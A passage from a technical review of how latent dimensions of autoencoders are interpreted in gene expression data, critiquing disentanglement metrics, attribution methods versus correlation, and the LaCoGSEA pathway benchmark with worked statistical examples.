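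Joshi and colleagues computed the latent values from the factors with formulas instead of training encoders, so poor training could not explain a misleading score. They used 1,000 samples and five factors, except when varying these numbers, and averaged over five random seeds. For R² and DCI, they fitted the prediction models on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest.

When each latent dimension was a rescaled copy of one factor, MCC and R² were correctly close to 1, even if the factors were correlated. Joshi and colleagues also tested an encoder whose latent dimensions were all different weighted sums of the factors. When they raised the correlation between the factors and kept the weights fixed, MCC rose as high as 0.97, almost the score of a perfect encoder. DCI-D was too low, near zero for almost any mixing, which makes a mixed code hard to tell from a useless one. The correlation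 did not distort R², but R² cannot detect mixing because a regression can undo it.

### Why correlated factors raise the score

Two factors are enough to show the cause. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the latent dimensions be

$$z_1 = f_1 + 0.5f_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.5f_1 + f_2.$$

The covariance of $f_1$ with $z_1$ is $1 + 0.5\rho$, and the variance of $z_1$ is $1 + 0.25 + \rho$. Therefore

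$$\operatorname{corr}(f_1, z_1) = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}.$$

The same steps give a correlation of $(0.5 + \rho)/\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}$ between $f_1$ and $z_2$, the wrong pair. By symmetry, $f_2$ has the same two correlations, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ swapped.

| Quantity | Independent factors | Factors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched correlation ($f_1$ with $z_1$) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
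| Wrong pair ($f_1$ with $z_2$) | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| R² for each factor from both dimensions | 1 | 1 |

The encoder is the same in both columns. The matched correlation rises because $f_2$ has become nearly a copy of $f_1$, so adding half of $f_2$ to $z_1$ hardly changes it. But the correlation for the wrong pair rises much more, and MCC does not include it. An analyst would see the problem in the whole matrix or in the correlation between the latent dimensions.

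The matched correlation reaches its minimum of 0.87 at $\rho = -0.5$ and approaches 1 again as $\rho$ approaches −1.

Gene lists have the same weakness. Suppose gene A equals $f_1$ and gene B equals $f_2$, each plus independent noise of variance 1. If the factors are independent, the genes' correlations with $z_1$ are 0.63 and 0.32, so A ranks well above B in the list for $z_1$. If the factors are correlated at 0.9, the genes' correlations with $z_1$ are 0.70 and 0.68. That gap is about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 samples, so genes from both programmes would be mixed together at the top of the list.

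### Random, missing and surplus dimensions

MCC can also be high when the latent values are pure noise. For each factor it looks for a good match among $m$ candidates, and with few samples some candidate will match by luck. Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for MCC with random latent values and $n$ samples:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MCC}] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

In their simulations, MCC was about 0.3 for random latent values when $m/n$ was 0.1, and 0.83 when it was 0.5. R² stayed near zero throughout, because a chance fit does not generalize to held-out samples. They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever $m/n$ is 0.1 or more.

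The direction of this result is certain, but the threshold is doubtful. Their formula depends on $(\ln m)/n$, not $m/n$, so it gives 0.48 for ten latent dimensions with 20 samples but 0.08 for 1,000 dimensions with 2,000 samples, although $m/n$ is the same. The 0.83 is also hard to explain. With independent Gaussian dimensions, the best match for a factor has an average absolute correlation of about 0.42 for ten dimensions and 20 samples, and 0.51 for five dimensions and ten samples. MCC cannot exceed that average. Joshi and colleagues attribute part of the excess to the heavier tails of small samples, but these two averages already include that effect.

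MCC can also fail to detect missing factors. An encoder that kept only one of ten factors still had an MCC of 1, because the average covers only matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors dropped. It correctly stayed near 1 when the only missing factor was the cube of one that remained. But when the missing factor was a function of two others, R² fell even though no information was lost. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a table of strong gene correlations whether the bottleneck left out any programmes.

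With more latent dimensions than factors, every score failed in at least one case. One encoder represented each factor $f$ by several nonlinear functions, such as $\sin f$ and $\cos f$, which together determine $f$ over a limited range. MCC can match only one of these functions to the factor, and it fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten. For linear mixtures, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors, although each dimension still mixed factors. R² dropped sharply for an encoder that combined nonlinear functions of single factors with nonlinear mixtures of factors. With nonlinear encoders, R² also needed about 500 samples to become stable.

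Sparse autoencoders may also split one factor between several latent dimensions. The sine and cosine result suggests that a modest correlation between a factor and its best-matching dimension is weak evidence that the network has missed the factor.

### Suppressors in a linear classifier

Joshi and colleagues know the underlying factors but have no raw features, so their experiments cannot show whether correlation identifies the right inputs. Other studies use small images in which the researchers choose which pixels contain the signal.

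In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023, first released in 2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated two classes of 8 by 8 pixel images. The class changes the pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affects the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels are therefore suppressors. All pixels also contain correlated noise.

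The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each pixel with each attribution method, ignoring the sign of the score. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Result with a signal present |
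|---|---|
| Pattern (covariance with the classifier's output) | Best group, near 1 at the strongest signal |
| Pearson correlation with the output | Runner-up, with more variation between datasets |
| SHAP | Moderate |
| LIME | About 0.6 |
| Permutation importance | About 0.6 |

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, and it highlighted the upper right corner, as did SHAP and LIME. Permutation importance rated the suppressors in the upper right as more important than the undisturbed signal in the lower left. In a harder version with signal only in the upper left, the methods sensitive to suppressors had many more false positives among their top pixels, and the covariance pattern remained among the best methods.

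Pearson correlation came second because the disturbance adds variance to the upper left pixels, which lowers their correlation with the output but not their covariance. These pixels were therefore false negatives in some datasets.

Covariance does best partly because of how the test defines importance. Wilming and colleagues call a pixel important if it depends statistically on the class, and in their linear data the covariance measures exactly that. If they had defined important pixels as those the classifier needs, the suppressors would have counted as important and the weights would have done best. So the experiment is good evidence that covariance finds pixels related to the output in finite, noisy samples, but not that it finds the pixels the classifier uses.

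### Nonlinear classifiers

The linear result might not hold for a neural network. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a harder benchmark from 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block, or both, on a noisy background. In one version, neighbouring background pixels are correlated, which turns pixels near the shapes into suppressors. Many of the 16 attribution methods they tested did no better than random scores or simple edge detectors, neither of which uses the classifier.

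In one of Clark and colleagues' problems, each image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two signs agree. Each pixel taken alone is independent of the class, just as the product of two random signs is independent of either sign, although Clark and colleagues say that the pixels of the shapes depend statistically on the class here too. Any score that considers one pixel at a time, such as correlation, would therefore miss every pixel that matters.

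PatternLocal, the method that computes a pattern around one sample, can succeed on this problem because the sign of one shape is nearly constant in a small enough neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues tested it on three of the benchmark's problems, each with correlated and uncorrelated backgrounds. The comparison included LIME, five gradient-based methods and two edge detectors. PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the problem with the two signs. As the background became more correlated, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable.

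It also did best when the shapes could move and rotate on an uncorrelated background. With a correlated background, it still beat the other attribution methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors easily find sharp-edged blocks on a smooth background, so this result reflects a weakness of the benchmark as much as of the method.

Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation images by comparing its scores with the correct pixels. This makes the results look better than they would in practice, because an analyst with real data has no correct pixels to tune against. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several gradient methods had none.

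The results were less favourable on their second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions. A network classified the lesions as compact or irregular, so a good method should highlight them. The table gives two error measures, and lower is better for both. Distance is how far the importance would have to move to cover the lesions exactly, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Misplaced importance is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

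| Method | Distance, all scores | Misplaced, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Misplaced, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

(Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. GradientShap is a related approximation to SHAP.)

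The gradient methods had fewer false positives than PatternLocal when all scores counted. When only the highest scores counted, PatternLocal placed importance closest to the lesions, but the gradient methods still placed less importance outside them on average, with large differences between images. PatternLocal scored patches of pixels instead of single pixels, and a patch that crosses the edge of a lesion cannot match it exactly. This probably explains some of the misplaced importance, though LIME used patches too. On these scans, there is strong evidence that using covariance improves on LIME, but only weak evidence that it improves on gradients.

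### Removing the correlations first

If correlated features cause the false positives, removing the correlations before training might prevent them. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using an 8-by-8-pixel version of the same benchmark with 10,000 images per problem. They applied four transforms that whiten the pixels and a fifth, partial regression, that replaces each pixel with the part that cannot be predicted from the other pixels. They retrained the classifiers on each version and applied 16 attribution methods, including gradients, SHAP and LIME.

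Correlated backgrounds lowered the precision of the attributions, measured as the share of the highest-scoring pixels that were correct. The three whitening transforms that treat all pixels symmetrically restored average precision to nearly its level on uncorrelated backgrounds. Partial regression and a transform that processes the pixels in a fixed order helped less. The gains varied by attribution method, so whitening did not reliably restore precision for every method.

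Their analysis of a problem with two features gave the opposite ranking: only partial regression brought the suppressor's weight to zero. A worked case shows why neither result settles the matter. Let the class $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $x_1$ be $y$ plus noise, and let $x_2$ be noise alone. Both noises have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Symmetric whitening based on the covariance matrix turns the second feature into

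$$x_2' = -0.30x_1 + 1.18x_2.$$

The original $x_2$ is independent of the class, but $x_2'$ has a correlation of −0.30 with the class because it contains some of $x_1$. A nonzero weight on $x_2'$ is therefore not a mistake, but it should not be interpreted as describing $x_2$.

Partial regression replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, which is the best linear combination for predicting the class. The classifier no longer needs the suppressor $x_2$ because the preprocessing has already used it.

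Once whitening has made the features uncorrelated with variance 1, a linear model's weights equal the covariances between its output and the features, so filter and pattern coincide. This helps if the whitened features still resemble the originals, as they can with 64 pixels and 10,000 images. In a gene expression study with more genes than samples, however, each whitened "gene" could be a mixture of thousands of genes. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors.

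### From these experiments to autoencoders

The suppressor results also apply, with little change, to a linear encoder when a latent dimension replaces the classifier's output. For a nonlinear encoder, correlation can fail as it does on the problem with the two signs.

It is harder to infer from classifiers how often this happens in practice. Discarding the disturbance in the upper right corner can help a classifier, whereas an autoencoder must reconstruct those pixels, so encoding the disturbance helps it. The autoencoder may give the disturbance its own latent dimension or mix it with the signal, and none of the classifier benchmarks measures how often either happens.

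Two of the MCC results also apply to correlations with genes. Correlated programmes can make a latent dimension that mixes several of them appear to represent only one, whether the analyst compares it with factors or with genes. Searching many genes also raises the highest correlation expected by chance, as searching many factors does. If 16,736 genes were independent of each other and unrelated to the latent dimension, the formula would give a highest correlation of about 0.05 with LaCoGSEA's 7,429 breast cancer samples, but 0.44 with 100 samples. Real genes are correlated, which lowers both figures. Chance correlations are therefore a serious concern in a small study, though a minor one in LaCoGSEA's largest dataset.

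A direct test would use simulated expression data, where researchers know which genes belong to each programme and how strongly the programmes correlate. They would train nonlinear autoencoders on the data from several random starts and correlate every latent dimension with every gene. They could then compare each dimension's most correlated genes, separately, with the genes in the programme it tracks best and with the genes that change the dimension when their values are edited. Joshi and colleagues leave learned encoders to future work, and the attribution studies train only classifiers, so none of them has run this test.

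## Benchmarks against known biological pathways

Zheng and Bryson test LaCoGSEA on real tissue samples using catalogues of thousands of known pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. If a latent dimension tracks a biological process, the genes that correlate with it should include many from one of these pathways. In data from patients with a disease, at least one dimension should also correlate with many genes from a pathway that earlier research has linked to that disease.

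### How gene set enrichment analysis works

Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues developed GSEA in *Gene set enrichment analysis* (2005) because single genes often change too little to stand out from noise. They argue that a 20% increase in every gene of a metabolic pathway may matter more than a 20-fold increase in one gene. A preliminary version of GSEA had already found a small change shared across genes in muscle from people with diabetes, where the genes for one energy-producing process were only 20% less active on average.

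GSEA starts with a list of all $N$ genes, sorted by a score $r_j$. It goes down the list and keeps a running total, which changes at gene $j$ by

$$\frac{|r_j|}{\sum_{i \in S}|r_i|} \;\text{ if } j \in S, \qquad -\frac{1}{N - N_S} \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where $S$ is the pathway's gene set and $N_S$ is its size. The enrichment score is the running total's largest departure from zero. Suppose six genes have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.6, and the pathway consists of the first and third. The total goes up to 0.69, down to 0.44, up to 0.75 and then back to zero in three equal steps, so the enrichment score is 0.75. A pathway with its genes at the bottom of the list would have a negative score.

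Standard GSEA judges whether a score is unusually large by shuffling the sample labels, such as "patient" and "control", and ranking the genes again. Shuffling labels preserves the correlations between genes. In the pre-ranked form, the user supplies a list of genes already ranked, so the software can only compare the pathway with random gene sets of the same size. This ignores the correlations and therefore overstates significance, as Subramanian and colleagues warn. Both forms then adjust the score for gene set size, which gives the normalised enrichment score. They also estimate a false discovery rate (FDR), the probability that a pathway with such a score is a false positive.

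GSEA can rank genes by comparing two groups or, according to its user guide, by Pearson correlation with any continuous variable. Subramanian and colleagues mention a study that ranked genes by their correlation with a single gene, cyclin D1. LaCoGSEA uses a latent dimension as the continuous variable.

### From gene lists to pathway scores

Zheng and Bryson take the logarithm of the expression values, train the autoencoder and sort the genes by their correlation with each latent dimension. The rest of the pipeline has four steps.

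1. Run pre-ranked GSEA on every list, using a pathway collection such as KEGG, a database of metabolic and signalling pathways.
2. Count a pathway as detected by a dimension if its FDR is below 0.05.
3. Rank the pathways within each dimension, and keep each pathway's best rank among the dimensions that detect it.
4. Compute each pathway's activity score in every sample, which is the sum of the latent values weighted by the pathway's normalised enrichment scores.

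Step 3 produces the benchmark's main measure, and step 4 produces the scores for grouping patients. Zheng and Bryson used eight datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | Genes | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-B, breast cancer | 7,429 | 16,736 | Pathway counts, subtypes |
| METABRIC, breast cancer | 1,992 | 16,736 | Pathway counts |
| TCGA, lung cancer | 1,128 | 20,531 | Subtypes |
| Lymphoma | 420 | 22,880 | Target pathways |
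| Alzheimer's disease | 253 | 22,880 | Target pathways |
| Trauma | 184 | 22,880 | Target pathways |
| Heart failure | 51 | 26,243 | Target pathways |
| Liver disease | 30 | 15,911 | Target pathways |

### Counting pathways as the code grows

The first test compared the autoencoder with PCA at 1 to 128 latent dimensions by counting the pathways that at least one dimension detected. Because more dimensions mean more chances of a false positive, Zheng and Bryson divided the significance threshold by the number of dimensions. In SCAN-B, the autoencoder's count levelled off after about four dimensions in all three pathway collections. In one collection, made up of cancer-related gene signatures, it settled at 138, while PCA's count fell below 70 at 128 dimensions. The autoencoder's advantage was smaller in METABRIC.

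Zheng and Bryson attribute the drop in PCA's pathway count to its perpendicular components, which may split overlapping biological processes. This could explain why later components add few pathways, but not why the total falls. The first four components are the same whether the analyst keeps four or 128, so adding components cannot by itself remove a pathway from the count. Only the stricter significance threshold can do that, as it falls from 0.0125 with four components to 0.0004 with 128.

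The autoencoder, by contrast, is trained as a new network at each size. Several of its latent dimensions may follow the same strong programme, and each one gives that programme's pathways another chance to pass the threshold. The correlations between latent dimensions would show how often this happens.

A higher count is also not necessarily better, because many gene sets overlap and a few shared genes can make several of them significant. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, three pathways that ranked high in tumour cells with a mutated *p53* gene shared four of the genes responsible for their scores. The autoencoder detected 138 of the 189 signatures currently listed in the cancer collection of MSigDB, the gene set database that accompanies GSEA, but these may represent far fewer separate findings.

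### Agreement with cancer subtypes

Zheng and Bryson next tested whether the activity scores, computed from 64 latent dimensions, separate known types of breast cancer. They grouped the SCAN-B samples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the groups with the PAM50 subtypes that clinicians use. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of samples belongs together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

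| Source of the pathway scores | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| LaCoGSEA | 0.372 |
| PCA | 0.240 |
| ssGSEA | 0.185 |
| GSVA | 0.126 |

The last two methods calculate pathway scores directly from the expression values, without learning a code from the whole cohort. LaCoGSEA clearly did best, although its 0.372 is far from full agreement. PAM50 subtypes are based on gene expression, so this result shows that the scores recover a known pattern in the same kind of data, not that they predict something independent such as survival.

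The gap between LaCoGSEA and PCA may partly reflect the scale of the latent values. The first principal component usually has a much larger variance than the others. If it has ten times the variance of the second, and a pathway has equal enrichment scores on both, the first component accounts for 91% of the variance that the two contribute to the activity score. Many pathway scores could then be near copies of the first component, and k-means would cluster mostly on that component. Zheng and Bryson standardise the activity scores before clustering, but this does not change the mix of components within each score. Rescaling the components to equal variance before calculating the scores would be a simple test of this explanation.

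An activity score is a weighted sum of latent values, so it contains no information that those values lack. Clustering the 64 latent values directly would show whether the pathway weights help separate the subtypes or the latent values are enough alone.

Most of the pathways that differed between subtypes were plausible. Basal-like tumours, which are aggressive, had higher scores for the cell cycle, DNA replication and p53 signalling. Luminal A tumours had higher scores for fatty acid metabolism and for peroxisomes, the cell compartments that break down some fats. The lung cancer results were harder to interpret. Steroid hormone biosynthesis was among the top pathways for squamous tumours. Zheng and Bryson relate the squamous results to changes in membrane lipids and sugars, which do not obviously explain a hormone pathway.

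### Ranking pathways linked to a disease

The comparison with SHAP and DeepLIFT used the five smaller datasets. For each disease, Zheng and Bryson chose KEGG pathways linked to it in the literature and recorded how high each method ranked them. They gave a penalty rank of 100 to any pathway a method failed to detect.

| Method | Mean rank of target pathways (lower is better) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
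| LaCoGSEA | 17.5 | 95% |
| SHAP and DeepLIFT on the autoencoder | 44.7 to 77.0 | Substantially lower |
| Differential expression (t-test between groups) | 73.6 | 29% |

Coverage is the share of targets that a method retrieved. In the liver dataset, which had only 30 samples, LaCoGSEA ranked Notch signalling and glycolysis first and was the only method to detect two other target pathways.

Zheng and Bryson explain the result by the structure of pathways. A pathway can contain dozens of genes that rise and fall together, and GSEA gives a high score only if many of them are near the same end of the list. If 100 genes carry nearly the same signal, an encoder can average all of them or use any five and produce almost the same code. An attribution method would then give high scores to 100 genes in one network and to five in another. Correlation would rank the genes nearly the same way in both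 networks, which is useful when searching for active programmes.

### Do SHAP and DeepLIFT look for the fewest genes?

Zheng and Bryson go further and say that SHAP and DeepLIFT are designed to identify a minimal subset of features sufficient for a prediction. The definitions of the two methods contain no such aim. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the SHAP value of feature $i$ as

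$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In words, SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the output for this sample and the average output.

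Lundberg and Lee also show how to compute SHAP values by fitting a suitably weighted linear model. LIME can penalise the complexity of its linear model, which would favour explanations with few features, but they prove that this penalty must be zero for SHAP. DeepLIFT divides the whole difference in output between a sample and a reference input among the features, also without limiting how many receive a share.

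SHAP and DeepLIFT scores can still be concentrated in a few genes for other reasons. For a linear encoder, assuming independent features, the SHAP value of gene $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, so a gene whose weight $w_j$ is zero scores zero, however strongly it correlates with the latent dimension. If the encoder relies on a few genes from each pathway, the scores will be concentrated in those genes. LaCoGSEA's penalty on absolute weights encourages the encoder to rely on few genes.

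The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose genes A and B are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder computes $z = A$. In a sample where both genes equal 1, SHAP with the independence assumption assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. Without that assumption, knowing B alone changes the expected value of $z$ to 0.8, and the SHAP values are

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_A = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6.$$

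This version does credit a gene that the encoder ignores. The user chooses $v$, and that choice materially affects the result (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). But the two genes' attributions must still add up to a fixed total, whereas their correlations with $z$ are 1 and 0.8. Zheng and Bryson are therefore right that correlation produces denser gene lists than many attributions, but wrong about the cause.

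### How much could chance explain?

LaCoGSEA's main measure is the best rank over all its latent dimensions, which Zheng and Bryson set to 64 after the first test. Differential expression gets a single list. MSigDB's older KEGG collection has 186 pathways. If a pathway has a random position in each of 64 independent lists of that length, its expected best rank is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{186}\left(\frac{k}{186}\right)^{64} \approx 3.4.$$

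A randomly placed pathway has an expected rank of 93.5 in a single list of 186. With the newer KEGG collection of 658 pathways, its expected best rank over 64 lists would be about 10.6, still better than LaCoGSEA's mean of 17.5. Ranking first is also weak evidence, since a randomly placed pathway has a 29% chance of coming first in at least one of 64 lists of 186.

These figures do not apply the rule that a pathway must be significant, which the next table includes. The table assumes that a target's position is random in every list, that each list has a fixed number of significant pathways at the top, and that undetected targets receive the penalty rank of 100.

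| Independent lists | Significant pathways per list | Targets detected | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 95 |
| 64 | 1 | 29% | 71 |
| 64 | 2 | 50% | 51 |
| 64 | 4 | 75% | 26 |
| 64 | 10 | 97% | 6 |

With ten significant pathways per list, random placement would give slightly higher coverage than LaCoGSEA and a much better mean rank. LaCoGSEA's rankings may still be better than random, because its latent dimensions overlap and its 64 lists therefore provide fewer than 64 independent chances to rank a target pathway highly. But the reported figures alone are not enough to establish that it finds disease pathways better than chance. A simple control would be to compute the best rank of every KEGG pathway with no known link to the disease. If those ranks also averaged about 17, LaCoGSEA would be ranking the target pathways no better than unrelated ones.

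The table also suggests another explanation for the low scores of SHAP and DeepLIFT. Their mean ranks are similar to those for random placement with one or two significant pathways per list. Correlation places genes that vary together near each other in the list, and pre-ranked GSEA overstates the significance of such clusters. Rankings by correlation may therefore produce more significant pathways of every kind, including the targets. Comparing the total number of significant pathways for each method would help test this explanation.

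The penalty has a large effect on the result for differential expression. If the method detected 29% of the targets and the other 71% received a rank of 100, the penalties contribute about 71 to its mean of 73.6, and the targets it detected have an average rank of about 9. The same calculation for LaCoGSEA gives about 13. Both estimates assume that coverage and mean rank describe the same targets and that every target outside the coverage figure received the penalty. If so, differential expression missed most of the targets but, on average, ranked the ones it found at least as high as LaCoGSEA ranked the ones it found.

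The benchmark is also small. Coverage of 95% and 29% cannot come from one target in each of five datasets, so some diseases must have had several. The smallest number of targets that fits both figures is 21, of which LaCoGSEA would have found 20 and differential expression six. With so few targets, the choice of each one affects the result, and many pathways have some published link to a disease as widely studied as Alzheimer's. A list fixed before the analysis, or chosen by outside experts, would be more convincing.

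Differential expression ranks pathways by how much they differ between patients and controls, whereas LaCoGSEA can receive credit for a target pathway that ranks well in any latent dimension, including one that tracks age or sex and is unrelated to the disease. A good rank therefore shows that the pathway varies in the tissue, but not that it varies with the disease.

### Separating correlation from the autoencoder

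LaCoGSEA combines a nonlinear code with a correlation score, so its advantage could come from either. Comparing it with SHAP and DeepLIFT on the same autoencoder keeps the code fixed and changes the score. The result favors correlation, with two reservations. First, Zheng and Bryson combine the attributions for individual samples "into global gene rankings" without specifying whether each latent dimension gets its own ranking. If it does not, SHAP and DeepLIFT had fewer chances than LaCoGSEA to detect a pathway. Second, ranking genes by the size of their attributions mixes genes that rise with the dimension and genes that fall with it, while LaCoGSEA keeps them at opposite ends. If the attribution rankings were unsigned, part of LaCoGSEA's advantage could come from keeping the sign rather than from using correlation.

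PCA with correlations is the fairest control for the autoencoder because it uses the same score and also produces many lists. Zheng and Bryson report that LaCoGSEA substantially outperformed the PCA methods, but they show the mean rank of PCA with correlations only in a plot. The number of lists is also not quite equal, because the liver dataset, where LaCoGSEA's lead was especially striking, has only 30 samples. PCA therefore has at most 29 components with any variance in that dataset, too few for 64 meaningful lists.

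They also ran PCA with the absolute values of its weights. Within a component, weights and correlations rank standardised genes identically, so any difference between the two PCA rankings must come from the sign or from the genes' different variances. PCA therefore cannot show whether correlation has a more general advantage over weights.

The evidence that the autoencoder helps is thus mainly the subtype result and the pathway counts, which have the problems of scale and repeated dimensions described above. The evidence that correlation works better than attribution is somewhat stronger, and it agrees with the experiments on synthetic images, where correlation found pixels related to a linear classifier's output more reliably than SHAP did.

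### A comparison that favoured attribution

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal codes of two models of single-cell gene expression, scVI and scGPT, using two immune-cell datasets of 592,317 and 329,762 cells. To interpret a latent dimension, they took the ten cells in which it was most active and matched each with the three most similar cells in which the dimension was inactive. They then replaced the active cell's gene values, one at a time, with those from an inactive match and measured how much the latent value fell. They used the average fall for each gene as its attribution score, ranked the genes by this score, and ran GSEA on the ranking.

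Claye and colleagues compared the attribution ranking with one based on differential expression between active and inactive cells. When they replaced genes cumulatively from the top of each list, the latent value fell further with the attribution ranking. They conclude that attribution more precisely identifies the genes that influence a latent dimension.

The conclusion is sound, but the test favours attribution because the attribution scores come from the same kind of replacement that the test uses. The test also measures which genes the model uses, whereas the LaCoGSEA benchmark depends on which genes vary together, so correlation could win one test and lose the other on the same network. The differential expression ranking also sorted genes by the size of the change in their average expression, not by Pearson correlation.

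Their data also differ from Zheng and Bryson's in a way that weakens the case for dense gene lists. The biological processes in their pathway collection included, on average, only 3.6 of scGPT's 1,200 input genes and 9.1 of scVI's 8,000. A ranking that singles out a few genes may be adequate for such small sets. For larger groups of redundant genes, replacing one gene at a time could miss most of the pathway, because the remaining genes would keep the latent value high.

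Even with attribution, nearly half of the latent dimensions could be interpreted by neither an immunologist nor GSEA on the attribution scores. Claye and colleagues did not test whether GSEA on the differential expression ranking would have interpreted more, and Zheng and Bryson did not test whether replacing their top genes changes the code.

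## Comparisons with chance, random directions and untrained networks

In a dataset with 30 samples, a gene and a latent dimension can have a correlation of 0.7 by chance. With so few samples, two unrelated variables have a correlation beyond ±0.36 one time in 20. LaCoGSEA's score matrix for its liver dataset covers 15,911 genes and 64 latent dimensions, so it contains about a million scores, any of which could be extreme by chance.

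The table shows how large the most extreme value in the matrix would typically be if every gene–dimension pair were unrelated, normally distributed and independent of the other pairs.

| Dataset | Samples | Typical largest chance correlation | Smallest correlation that passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 30 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Heart failure | 51 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 253 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
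| SCAN-B, breast cancer | 7,429 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Correlations between real genes lower these maxima somewhat, but they also make chance correlations occur in groups. If one cell division gene correlates with a latent dimension by chance, the others probably will too, and the genes at the top of the list will look like a real finding.

SCAN-B has the opposite problem, because the cohort is so large that even very weak correlations are significant. A correlation of 0.023 is significant at the 5% level but explains only 0.05% of the variance. Even after a strict correction for a million tests, a correlation of 0.063 is significant, and it explains only 0.4%. Nearly every gene can therefore be significantly associated with nearly every dimension, so the size of the correlation matters much more than its p-value.

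### Scores on new samples

Training adds another source of error, because a model fits chance patterns in its training samples along with the real structure. For example, PCA on 30 samples of pure noise, with 15,911 independent, standardised "genes", still returns a first component in which a typical gene has a weight of about 0.008. The formula for PCA correlations gives such a gene a correlation of about 0.19 with the component in the training samples. In new samples the expected correlation is only 0.008, because the genes are independent and each one contributes almost nothing to the component.

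The training samples give no warning of this, because the weights and the correlations agree perfectly there even though both describe noise.

An autoencoder with millions of parameters can also fit such chance patterns. Zheng and Bryson train on the whole cohort and compute their correlations on the same samples. Their weight penalties limit overfitting but do not measure how much remains. In SCAN-B, they could hold out 1,500 samples with little harm to training and correlate the genes with the codes of those samples. The liver dataset is too small for this. With ten held-out samples, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the scores would avoid training bias but be too noisy to use.

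### Correlated genes and false pathways

LaCoGSEA uses the pre-ranked form of GSEA, which ignores the correlations between genes in the same pathway. It may therefore protect less against chance results than one would expect from a method that tests many genes from a pathway together.

Suppose a pathway has $m$ genes, and their scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$. The variance of their mean score is

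$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\bar\rho\big].$$

A test that assumes independent genes omits the factor in brackets. For 100 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the true standard deviation is 2.44 times as large as the test assumes. A result that the test puts at the usual 5% threshold, 1.96 standard deviations from zero, is actually only 0.80 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone produces a result at least that far from zero 42% of the time.

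In *Camera*, Wu and Smyth (2012) confirmed this by simulating 10,000 datasets of 10,000 genes each, with no real difference between the two groups of samples. The 100 genes in the tested set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, and the rest were uncorrelated. Four existing tests that treat genes as independent gave a significant result in 37% to 42% of the datasets at a nominal 5% significance level.

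Their own test, CAMERA, estimates the average correlation from the data and includes the missing factor. Its error rate was 4.8%. It also lost little sensitivity, detecting a real difference 70% of the time in one simulation with independent genes, compared with 72% for an unadjusted test.

An average correlation of 0.05 is not unusual. Wu and Smyth examined 94 breast tumours and found positive average correlations in 96% of the gene sets, even after removing the differences between subtypes. A signature of 580 genes for basal-like cancer had an average correlation of 0.039, but because the set is so large, its variance inflation factor is 23.6. By the calculation above, such a set would be significant in an unadjusted 5% test 69% of the time even if there were no real effect.

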